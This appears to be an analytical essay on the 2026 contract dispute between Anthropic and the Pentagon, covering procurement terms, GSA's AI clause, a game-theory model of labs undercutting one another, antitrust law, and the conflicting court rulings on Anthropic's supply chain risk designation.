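Soon after OpenAI announced its agreement, Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, claimed on X that the Pentagon had offered Anthropic the same compromise and Anthropic had rejected it. He said OpenAI's contract combined the "all lawful use" standard, which xAI had also accepted, with references to existing law and some agreed safety mechanisms. He thought it mattered a great deal whether a contract's limits came from laws or from conditions that a company's chief executive would interpret.

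On 26 February, before OpenAI signed its deal, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the new wording in the Pentagon's last offer made almost no progress on either red line, and that it came with legal language that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will. Anthropic was therefore not comparing the two deals.

Neither side has published the full offer, so outsiders cannot check whether it matched OpenAI's. But Lewin's claim can only be about the 27 February agreement, which did not yet mention purchased data. If Amodei's leaked memo is accurate, the Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to delete a phrase about such data. Within days it agreed to wording on purchased data with OpenAI, and on 4 March Michael told Amodei that their own draft was very close. Lewin may have been right about the general approach, but by early March the Pentagon was willing to concede more than it had offered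 in late February. Offering every lab the same terms at that point might well have settled the dispute.

### xAI and the eight agreements of May

Much less is public about the other labs' terms. Apart from Lewin's remark, the main thing publicly known about xAI's agreement is that it covers classified work. Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", according to *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, a Reuters story published by Hiru News.

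On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. It added Oracle hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified* (2026). The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's labels for systems that hold secret and more sensitive information.

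The Pentagon said the companies had agreed to "lawful operational use", DW reported. A New York Times story in the Miami Herald described the agreement as allowing "any lawful use", the standard that Anthropic had resisted. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also said having many suppliers would help it avoid depending on a single one.

The announcement suggests that the companies all gave the Pentagon the same permission, but the limits on that permission can differ. OpenAI's February contract also began with "all lawful purposes" and then added exceptions. The eight companies also do very different things. Reflection is a start-up that makes open models, while Oracle mainly supplies cloud computing. Reflection would find it hard to match OpenAI's promise to run its own classifiers if the Pentagon ran Reflection's models on Pentagon machines.

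### The General Services Administration's clause

The best public example of a uniform AI clause comes from civilian purchasing. On 6 March, a week after the break with Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA) released a draft clause for AI contracts. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), by the law firm Burr & Forman, called it the most comprehensive attempt so far to define contractors' duties when supplying AI to the federal government.

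GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would have barred the AI from refusing a task because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights. Refusals that came from training could therefore have stayed, but the supplier would probably have had to remove separate filters that enforced company policy, such as OpenAI's classifiers.

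The draft also let the agency and the supplier agree, for any individual order, to revise the paragraph containing the licence and the rule on refusals. A lab could still have obtained a red line, but only if the agency was willing to grant it.

Industry objected strongly, and GSA rewrote the clause. The June version limited the government's licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026) but kept the rule against refusals (Mondaq, *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation*, 2026). The PSC (2026), a trade body for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for clearer limits on the clause's scope.

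GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. The clause applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes into or comes out of the model. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the clause still overrides a supplier's commercial agreements, so a lab cannot rely on its standard usage policy where the two conflict. The government can also suspend its use of a model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

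The clause is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's codified regulations for a category of contracts. It remains in force until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations, and MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that formal rulemaking will follow. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts but are not required to.

GSA's clause deals mostly with who owns government data, where the data may go and what suppliers must disclose, and it covers GSA's purchases rather than the Pentagon's classified agreements. It does not settle the question that divided the Pentagon and Anthropic, but it is useful evidence about common terms. Because GSA published its drafts, companies and civil liberties groups could object to the broad licence, and GSA narrowed it in a little over three months. Nobody outside the negotiations had a chance to object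 to the May agreements.

### What common terms would achieve

Common terms would do most to stop labs from undercutting one another. A lab that knows its rivals have the same contract has less reason to fear losing the work because of a limit in its own. It could also spend money on safeguards such as classifiers and cleared staff without worrying that a cheaper rival had promised fewer of them.

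Offering every lab the same terms would also save time. Michael and Amodei exchanged drafts for three months over a few phrases, and negotiations with each new lab that wants its own exceptions could take as long. The Pentagon's worry about the burden on military lawyers is a reason to oppose terms that vary between labs, rather than limits themselves. If all suppliers had the same two exceptions, officers would have to learn only one set of rules.

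Fairness matters because the government is a customer with public duties. Anthropic lost its place on the classified networks over wording, and the Pentagon then agreed to wording on a similar subject with OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival. Even if no official intended to favour OpenAI, this made the outcome seem to depend on which lab officials preferred. A published offer would let a losing lab see what it had turned down.

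Common terms would also make supply more predictable. If the Pentagon could replace one lab's model with another on the same terms, a dispute with one supplier would do less damage. Labs could plan products for government use without guessing what the next official might demand.

Labs can still compete on price and quality when the same limits apply to all of them. GSA's civilian deals have different discounts for Anthropic and OpenAI, while Google offered its Gemini models for $0.47 per agency, according to The Vanguard USA.

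### A game with two labs

A simple game shows how undercutting works. Two labs, A and B, each decide whether to insist on limits or accept any lawful use. The payoffs below are illustrative and stand for everything a lab cares about, including revenue, reputation and the uses it wants to prevent. Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B insists on limits | B accepts any lawful use |
|---|---|---|
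| A insists on limits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A accepts any lawful use | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B insists, A gets 3 by insisting and 4 by accepting. If B accepts, A gets 0 by insisting and 1 by accepting. Accepting is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both labs therefore accept and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had insisted. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individually sensible choices that leave everyone worse off.

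Labs that expect to play many times might avoid undercutting each other. Suppose each lab insists as long as the other does, and accepts forever once the other has undercut it. A lab that keeps insisting gets 3 every round, and one that undercuts gets 4 once and 1 in every later round. If *d* is how much a lab values the next round relative to this one, insisting is worthwhile when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/3. That condition is not demanding, but it assumes the rounds are alike. The first contract on a classified network may bring experience and contacts that decide the later ones, which would make undercutting more tempting than it is in this model.

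Suppose the government makes both labs the same offer and promises not to make side deals. Neither lab can win the whole contract by conceding more, so the payoff of 4 for undercutting a rival's terms disappears. If the offer includes limits, both labs accept it and get 3 each. If it allows any lawful use, both accept it and get 1 each, because a lab that declined alone would get 0. The common offer ends the undercutting, but whoever writes it decides whether the labs get 3 or 1, so a government that wants any lawful use can still get the result that undercutting would have given it.

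So far the government buys from the labs even when both insist. If it would walk away instead, both labs get 0 when they insist together, and the table changes:

| | B insists on limits | B accepts any lawful use |
|---|---|---|
| A insists on limits | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| A accepts any lawful use | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each lab still does better by accepting, whatever the other does. But the labs are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because they do better when both accept than when both insist on limits. A shared floor would now harm the labs that kept to it. Nor would this government make an open offer with limits, since it would rather have no contract than one with limits.

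In practice the labs would be unsure whether the government meant its threat to walk away. If it walks away with probability *p*, each lab's expected payoff from insisting together is 3(1 − *p*), which is more than 1 as long as *p* is below two thirds. Walking away would hurt the government, since it cannot easily build a frontier model itself. The Pentagon never had to test the threat in February, because OpenAI was willing to sign.

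The game leaves out a lot. OpenAI's agreement fell somewhere between the two choices, because it accepted all lawful purposes but also obtained some limits. Anthropic apparently preferred losing the contract to accepting the Pentagon's terms, so its payoff for accepting was probably lower than the table assumes. The payoffs also cover only the labs. A limit that gives each lab a payoff of 3 might also deprive the military of something it needs, or protect many people outside the game.

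### Low standards and different models

The most serious objection, which is clear from the game, is that a common offer could lock every lab into a low standard. Under separate contracts, a lab with strong views could at least try to negotiate exceptions, which a uniform contract would rule out. This is a good reason to make the common terms a minimum that individual labs could improve on. But if the government promised to extend every improvement to all labs, it would be less willing to grant any, because each concession would apply to the whole industry.

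A uniform clause can also impose one administration's politics on every supplier. GSA's early drafts required "unbiased AI principles", which the final clause mostly dropped. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still objected to the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", because officials could define that term as they liked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the remaining wording on accuracy left officials some room to pressure suppliers, though less than before. Both spoke to FedScoop for *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

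Models also differ, so identical terms may not suit them equally well. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons rested on what Claude could reliably do, and another lab's model might be better or worse at the same task. A ban on a named use cannot account for these differences, but a contract could require the same tests of every model and allow each use only after a model had passed the test for it. OpenAI's contract already requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous weapons before deployment. A government under pressure to deploy quickly would have a conflict of interest in testing its own supplier's model, so independent testers would have to take part.

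Basing permissions on test results suits concerns about reliability better than concerns about surveillance. A more accurate model makes mass surveillance more effective, so a model that passed every test would give people more reason to worry. Limits on surveillance should therefore be the same for every model, while permission to use a model in weapons can depend on its test results.

Common terms can also favour large companies. Under OpenAI's package, a supplier needs to run its own filters in a classified cloud and employ engineers with security clearances. A small lab might accept the same red lines but be unable to do this. The offer should specify the required result, such as the ability to detect forbidden uses, and let suppliers choose how to achieve it.

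### Secret terms and a powerful buyer

The public and the labs can't tell whether every lab has the same terms if the terms are secret. When the Pentagon announced the May agreements, officials gave no contract values, deployment dates or model names, according to *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026), an article on the minor technology site WinBuzzer. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's. The public can't check this claim against the other contracts, and OpenAI may have seen little of them.

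Secrecy also weakens the protection against undercutting. If labs cannot see one another's contracts, each may suspect that a rival has conceded more, and that suspicion could push it to concede too. The Pentagon could publish the clauses that permit or forbid types of use and keep operational details in a classified annex. An enemy would learn little from knowing that American law or policy bars the use of a model to monitor Americans. Members of Congress with clearances could compare the labs' versions of any clauses that had to stay secret.

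Another concern is that a common offer from the Pentagon is likely to be take-it-or-leave-it, because the Pentagon is the main buyer of classified military AI in the United States. AI labs have many other customers, and OpenAI's first Pentagon contract was tiny beside its commercial revenue. But the more suppliers the Pentagon has, the less any one refusal matters. Anthropic could negotiate for months partly because it was the only frontier lab on the classified networks. None of the eight companies that signed in May has that advantage.

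An open offer therefore needs something to balance the buyer's power. Publishing the terms helps a little. GSA's clause improved after suppliers and outside groups could argue against it in public, although the Pentagon may care less than a civilian agency about their objections. Allied governments could also offer the labs other defence work, but none of them buys on the Pentagon's scale. The labs could bargain together, but that would raise antitrust problems.

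### Antitrust law and joint refusals

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If sellers conspire against the government as a buyer, it can sue for three times its losses. A shared floor would be an agreement among competitors not to sell on certain terms, which American lawyers call a group boycott. Courts condemn some boycotts automatically and weigh the benefits and harms of others.

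Good motives are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that a group cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Labs that agreed on shared minimum terms would face a similar problem, because their best argument would be that competition over terms leads to dangerous uses.

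*FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) is closer to the labs' situation. Dentists had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurance companies that wanted them to check claims. They said that insurers might misread the X-rays and harm patients. As the labs' dispute would, theirs concerned the conditions of a service rather than its price, and the dentists lost. Labs could try to distinguish their case by arguing that a model too unreliable for a task is a bad product, and that refusing to sell it for that task does not reduce competition. That argument might work for autonomous weapons, but it would work less well for surveillance, where the labs object to the customer's purpose.

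The Constitution protects some political boycotts. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court applied that protection to a civil rights boycott of white merchants. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), it refused to extend the protection to a group of Washington lawyers who stopped taking publicly funded cases until the city raised their fees. Labs that boycotted together would fall between the two cases. They would not be asking for more money, but they would be sellers withholding a product from a customer.

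The labs have several other lawful options. Each can set and publish its own red lines, and these can be similar if the labs reach them independently. The labs can also accept the same government offer, because each agreement is then between one lab and its customer. The Defense Production Act lets the government approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Labs could use such agreements for joint testing or a minimum standard the government wanted, but not to resist the government.

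Labs may also lobby together. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would benefit them commercially. Labs could therefore jointly ask Congress to ban profiling Americans with purchased data, although agreeing among themselves to refuse that work might be illegal. A statute would also apply to labs that never joined the group and to agencies that no longer buy from any of its members.

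## The supply chain risk designation and other means of pressure

When a government and a lab cannot agree on terms, each can put pressure on the other. The government's options range from letting a contract lapse to forcing the lab to be its supplier.

| Government step, mildest first | What the company loses | Main limit on the step |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to renew a contract | Future sales to one agency | Very little |
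| Ending a contract early | The rest of that contract | The agency usually pays for work already done |
| Excluding the company as a supply chain risk | Sales to the agency, directly or through other contractors | Section 3252 or FASCSA |
| Ordering every agency to stop | All federal sales | The Constitution and purchasing law |
| Invoking the Defense Production Act | The right to refuse the work | The reach of the act, which is disputed |

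The last two rows could be in either order. A company that earns most of its money from the government would fear a federal ban more, while a lab that cares most about how people use its models would probably fear compulsion more. The court fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon was never about the first two rows. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the Pentagon as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

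A lab's mildest option is to refuse a contract term and offer to keep selling without it. It can also explain its refusal in public, sue, or stop supplying the government. Anthropic did the first three and offered to help end its supply in an orderly way.

Taking a dispute public can get voters, Congress and the lab's own staff involved, but it also makes it harder for officials to back down. Emil Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons for treating the company as a threat. A lawsuit can stop an unlawful punishment fairly quickly, but it cannot make the government want to be a customer. Judge Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction 17 days after it filed suit.

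A lab can withdraw a model immediately if it runs the model on its own servers. Anthropic could not switch Claude off on classified networks, so it could only have declined to deliver the next version. Even that was risky, because on 27 February President Trump told the company to help during the phase-out or face "major civil and criminal consequences". Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum in June barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves.

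### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, dates from 1950. Title I lets the president require companies to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before other orders. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilfully refusing to comply is a crime. In 2020 Trump invoked the act to make General Motors prioritise government orders for ventilators, which the company was already preparing to build.

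The Pentagon could probably have used the Defense Production Act to get priority access to Claude, which Anthropic already sold. It is much less clear that the act could have forced Anthropic to remove its restrictions. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a term of sale, and that a model retrained to drop its safeguards would be a new product.

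The government could have answered that Commerce can override those exceptions and that the act lets the president allocate services on the conditions he thinks necessary. It would also have had an easier case for cancelling two sentences in a contract than for ordering Anthropic to train a different model. Forced retraining would also raise a First Amendment question, because the amendment generally stops the government from forcing people to speak, and courts have barely begun to consider whether a model's output is its maker's speech.

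Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court ruled on any of this. Judge Lin still treated the threat as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage.

### How a designation works

The government has long been able to suspend or debar contractors for misconduct such as fraud, after giving them notice and a chance to reply. In 2010 Congress created a faster process, in the provision that became Section 3252, because it worried that foreign governments and other enemies could attack the Pentagon through the global supply chain for computer hardware and software. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

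Before excluding a supplier under Section 3252, the Secretary of Defense has to complete these steps:

1. He consults purchasing officials, and the under secretary for intelligence assesses the risk.
2. He states in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.
3. He notifies committees of Congress, and tells them which milder measures he considered and why they would not work.

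Hegseth announced the designation on X before two senior officials recommended it. Their recommendation cited a risk analysis by the department's chief information officer. Hegseth's letter gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal, but the company saw the documents behind the decision only after it had sued.

In his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be running a black box controlled by a hostile party. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could access a model already in use.

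FASCSA gives a similar power to the heads of federal agencies generally. It defines the danger more broadly, but requires the agency to tell the supplier about the proposed exclusion and give it 30 days to respond. An agency head who finds an urgent national security interest can act first and hear the supplier afterwards, and Hegseth used that exception. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic responded later, but its answers did not change Hegseth's findings.

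| | Section 3252 | FASCSA, § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a threat | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the threat might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance, though the Constitution may | Notice and 30 days to respond, which can come later in urgent cases |
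| Reach | Pentagon purchases for national security systems, including subcontracts | Information technology generally, and potentially all federal contracts |
| Court | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Anthropic had to sue twice on the same day because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that FASCSA challenges go straight to the appeals court. Neither law had much history to guide the judges. According to Lawfare, the only publicly reported use of either law before Hegseth acted was in September 2025.

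### The announced ban and the formal orders

The government announced a much wider ban on 27 February than it put into its formal orders. Hegseth's post barred the military's suppliers from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have stopped an Army boot maker from using Claude to write advertisements. It would also have affected Amazon, which sells computing to the military and also sells access to Claude.

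The formal Section 3252 order excluded Anthropic only from contracts and subcontracts involving national security systems. Two days after signing it, the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days and extended the prohibition to its contractors' defence work. MeriTalk reported in April, after the first court rulings, that defence contractors could not use Claude in work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere. A company that makes boots for the military could therefore have kept using Claude for its advertisements, though its lawyers might still have advised it to stop.

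Hegseth never withdrew his post. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the ban on all commercial activity and asked Judge Lin to assume he could not have meant it. She refused because the order took effect immediately and the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by giving fewer contracts to companies that ignored it.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin suspended the federal ban, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation in March, and ruled against all three permanently on 27 August. Her ruling on Section 3252 relied mainly on the statute's text, which covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. She read this as aimed at covert acts and hacks. Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms, and the government could give no concrete reason to expect the company to sabotage anything.

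She also found that Hegseth had failed to consider milder measures, as he was required to do. The record included his statement that none were available but no discussion of any. The six identical notices he sent to congressional committees contained no such discussion either. One obvious alternative was to stop using Claude through an ordinary purchasing decision.

The First Amendment ruling has consequences beyond this statute. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the punishment, and the government then had to show that it would have imposed it anyway. Judge Lin noted that the ban came the day after Amodei published his refusal, and she cited Hegseth's complaints about "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" and Michael's complaint about the press. The same restrictions had been in Anthropic's terms for two years without troubling the Pentagon.

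The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and would have done so even if the company had said nothing publicly. Judge Lin concluded that the refusal could not explain the designation. Signing would not have removed the supposed risk, she reasoned, since the government's lawyers also feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed.

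Judge Lin's inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Hegseth had threatened the designation over the contract terms two days before Amodei published his refusal. She answered that no official had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers were covering the dispute. Nobody can know what Hegseth would have done if Anthropic had refused privately and the newspapers had never reported it.

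Judge Lin also ruled that the government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before it labeled the company an adversary and took away its right to compete for federal work. She thought this would have prevented a mistake, since Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to deployed models. She saw no pressing emergency that might have excused the government from giving notice.

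The judge rejected one of Anthropic's main claims, that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers. Under her ruling, a president could therefore still tell agencies to stop using a product, given better reasons and a fairer process.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit seemed inclined towards the government from early on. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the 19 May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth. They formed the majority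 when the court ruled on 25 September.

Katsas, who wrote the opinion, focused on the word "manipulate". FASCSA covers the risk that anyone may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its use. According to a law firm's analysis in the National Law Review, he held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. On this reading, only the effect of a supplier's limit matters, whatever the reason for it. The majority accepted that Judge Lin could reasonably find no bad motive, but said that the words "adversary" and "subvert" in Section 3252 convey hostility, while "manipulate" does not.

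Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority also found it significant that Anthropic could in theory push updates to its software and that Claude had sometimes refused government tasks. The firm objects that Anthropic had resolved those refusals. The Pentagon tests each new model before use, which weakens the concern about updates. But tests can miss problems, and a department at war may reasonably refuse to rely on them alone.

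Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could have ended its contracts without labeling the company a threat to national security. The majority replied that ending them for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much, and noted reports that the company's value had since passed $900 billion. The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of every system that used Claude.

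On free speech, the majority found that Anthropic's public advocacy had not caused the exclusion. The Pentagon had tolerated that advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay, so the judges attributed the exclusion to the failed contract talks. They also excused the lack of advance notice because the government had to act quickly, citing the war with Iran.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. This is a standard way to read a list that ends in a general term. If "manipulate" included any design choice the buyer disliked, the references to sabotage and malice would add almost nothing. Constantin notes that the judge also thought the law's history suggested it was aimed at hostile states, not at a contractor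 openly enforcing its terms. Henderson warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith.

The text partly supports the majority. "Extract data", in the same list, need not involve malice, and Congress chose "any person" in 2018 although it already had the narrower "adversary" in Section 3252. But Henderson's reading gives the other verbs more meaning and better fits the usual sense of a supply chain attack. Hers seems the better reading overall, because on the majority's reading Congress would have turned a law against sabotage into a general power over suppliers' designs without saying so plainly.

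### Where the rulings conflict

The two results are compatible because the courts reviewed different orders under different statutes. A supplier that is too open and well-meaning to count as an adversary can still limit its product in a way that meets FASCSA's broader definition. The California injunction blocks the federal ban, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation, while the FASCSA order stays in force. A later post in the National Law Review advises contractors to treat that order as an active requirement unless a court or the Pentagon changes it.

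The reasoning is harder to reconcile, especially on free speech. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's statements were a substantial reason for its punishment, while the D.C. Circuit found no causal connection. Hegseth signed both formal orders on the same day in the same dispute, so it is a strain to reconcile the findings by saying that he and Trump posted in anger but that he signed the FASCSA order for sound reasons. The judges' underlying disagreement is about whether a company's refusal can be separated from its public explanation of it.

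The two courts also disagree about urgency. Judge Lin relied on *Hesai*, a D.C. Circuit decision from the week before, which required notice before the Pentagon put a lidar maker on its list of Chinese military companies. Five weeks later the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon act against Anthropic before giving notice, because of the war. Yet the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude, and Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after Hegseth signed the order.

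Both statutes require the Secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Judge Lin wanted evidence that he had considered alternatives, whereas the D.C. Circuit accepted the clean break as a sufficient reason. Since FASCSA now covers the same suppliers, has a looser definition, and sends challenges to a more deferential court, a Secretary has little reason to use Section 3252 against an American company again.

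### Three suppliers under the majority's rule

The majority's reading matters to every company that sells technology to the government. The table applies it to three hypothetical suppliers to show how broad it is. "Covered" means only that the supplier meets the definition of a supply chain risk. The Secretary would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough.

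| Supplier | FASCSA, majority | FASCSA, Henderson | Section 3252, Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly declines one feature | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hides a limit | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| Can change its product remotely | Probably covered | Covered only if it might do so subversively | Covered only if there is reason to expect sabotage |

Suppose a company sells the Army software that identifies objects in photographs. The company has trained the software not to identify faces and says so in its brochure. If the Army wanted face recognition, it would normally buy a different product. Under the majority's rule, it could also declare the company a supply chain risk, because the training stops the software from doing something the Army wants. A court might distinguish a tool that never had a feature from one whose maker suppressed it. That distinction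 would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which gets most of its abilities from one round of training and most of its refusals from another.

A contract term alone is a harder case. If the software could identify faces and only the licence forbade it, the company would not have changed the product. Anthropic's two red lines worked this way on classified networks, which is probably why Claude's training and past refusals mattered so much to the government's case.

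Suppose a maker of drone software secretly programs it to fail over one particular country. All three readings should cover this company, although a court applying Section 3252 would have to decide whether an American firm with a private political motive is "an adversary". The example also illustrates the best argument for the majority, which is that a hidden limit is hard to find and the motive behind it is even harder to prove, so a law that required proof of malice might fail when the Pentagon needed it most. But Henderson's reading allows for this, since the statute concerns risk and the government would need good grounds for suspicion rather than proof. According to Judge Lin, the government had no such grounds against Anthropic.

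A company that supplies the Pentagon's office software and updates it every week could alter or disable the product. The majority's definition therefore seems to cover the company, even if it has never misused its access. The first National Law Review analysis reaches the same conclusion about app developers and about online services that can cut off customers for not paying. Judge Lin had raised the problem a month earlier, writing that many defence IT vendors could slip unwanted functions into their updates if they wanted to. A definition that covers nearly every software supplier lets the Secretary choose which ones to exclude.

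OpenAI looks more exposed on this point than Anthropic was, because it runs and updates its own safeguards in the cloud. The Pentagon agreed to that arrangement, so a designation is unlikely while relations are good, but the majority's definition does not depend on whether the Pentagon agreed.

Some critics read the ruling too broadly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply chain risk. It probably would not, because FASCSA protects information technology products, not logistics services.

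Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the Pentagon, thinks the critics overlook the buyer's position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) responded to Judge Lin's decision by arguing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. He is right that a commander cares more about whether a tool works than why it failed. But the Pentagon could deal with that uncertainty by choosing another vendor, and the designation also shuts Anthropic out of other companies' defence work.

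Congress could narrow the designation power. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a July report from the California courtroom posted on the forum LessWrong, mentions a defence bill that would bar the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to have either the same three judges or the full court rehear the case. Full courts rarely rehear cases, and usually do so only when a panel has departed from precedent or the question is exceptionally important. Anthropic argued that both applied. According to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility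 or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Judge Lin's. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's warning that American companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

On 10 November, the America First Policy Institute urged the full court not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier AI poses to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government argued in its 18 November reply that the case raised no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek. That is hard to accept when two federal courts have read the same dispute in opposite ways and the majority's definition covers most software companies. The government has a better argument on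 the statutes, because the two courts interpreted different words and so did not strictly contradict each other.

The full court had not announced by 4 December whether it would rehear the case. Morse predicts that it will, but bases this on only three past reversals. If the court agrees, it would ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment while it reconsiders. The designation would still stay in force unless the judges also suspended it, which the panel declined to do in April. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

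## What an unresolved dispute does to later cooperation

OpenAI called the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic a very bad start to the next phase of collaboration, which implies that the harm would spread beyond the two of them. The claim depends on a chain of four steps:

1. A government and a lab fall out, and one of them loses far more than the contract.
2. Other labs, contractors, employees, investors and allied governments watch this happen.
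3. They conclude that working closely with the government is riskier than they had thought.
4. They hold back, by declining contracts, investing less or sharing less information.

Leaving the dispute unresolved matters most at the third step, because there is no settlement or final ruling to give onlookers a reason to change their minds. The first two steps clearly happened in 2026. The last two are harder to establish, because a company that has learned to fear the government can also respond by giving it what it wants.

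### Hold-up in both directions

Anthropic had already paid to develop special models for national security users, and it could sell them to few other customers. This exposed it to hold-up. Hart's theory predicts that once one side has sunk money into a relationship, the other can press it for better terms.

The Pentagon was vulnerable too, because it had built Claude into classified systems that it could not quickly rebuild. More than a week before the February deadline, a senior defence official told Axios that Anthropic's tools would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle", and that the Pentagon would punish the company for forcing its hand. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy treats the remark as evidence of retaliation. A buyer might also say this after discovering that a supplier has leverage over it.

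In an ordinary hold-up, a lab can lose its investment and the profit it expected. A supply chain risk designation can also cost it business elsewhere. Suppose a lab gains *G* from a contract if the relationship lasts and loses *L* in other sales if it breaks down, which happens with probability *q*. Ignoring the cost of preparing for the work, the contract is worth signing only if (1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*, or equivalently *q* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

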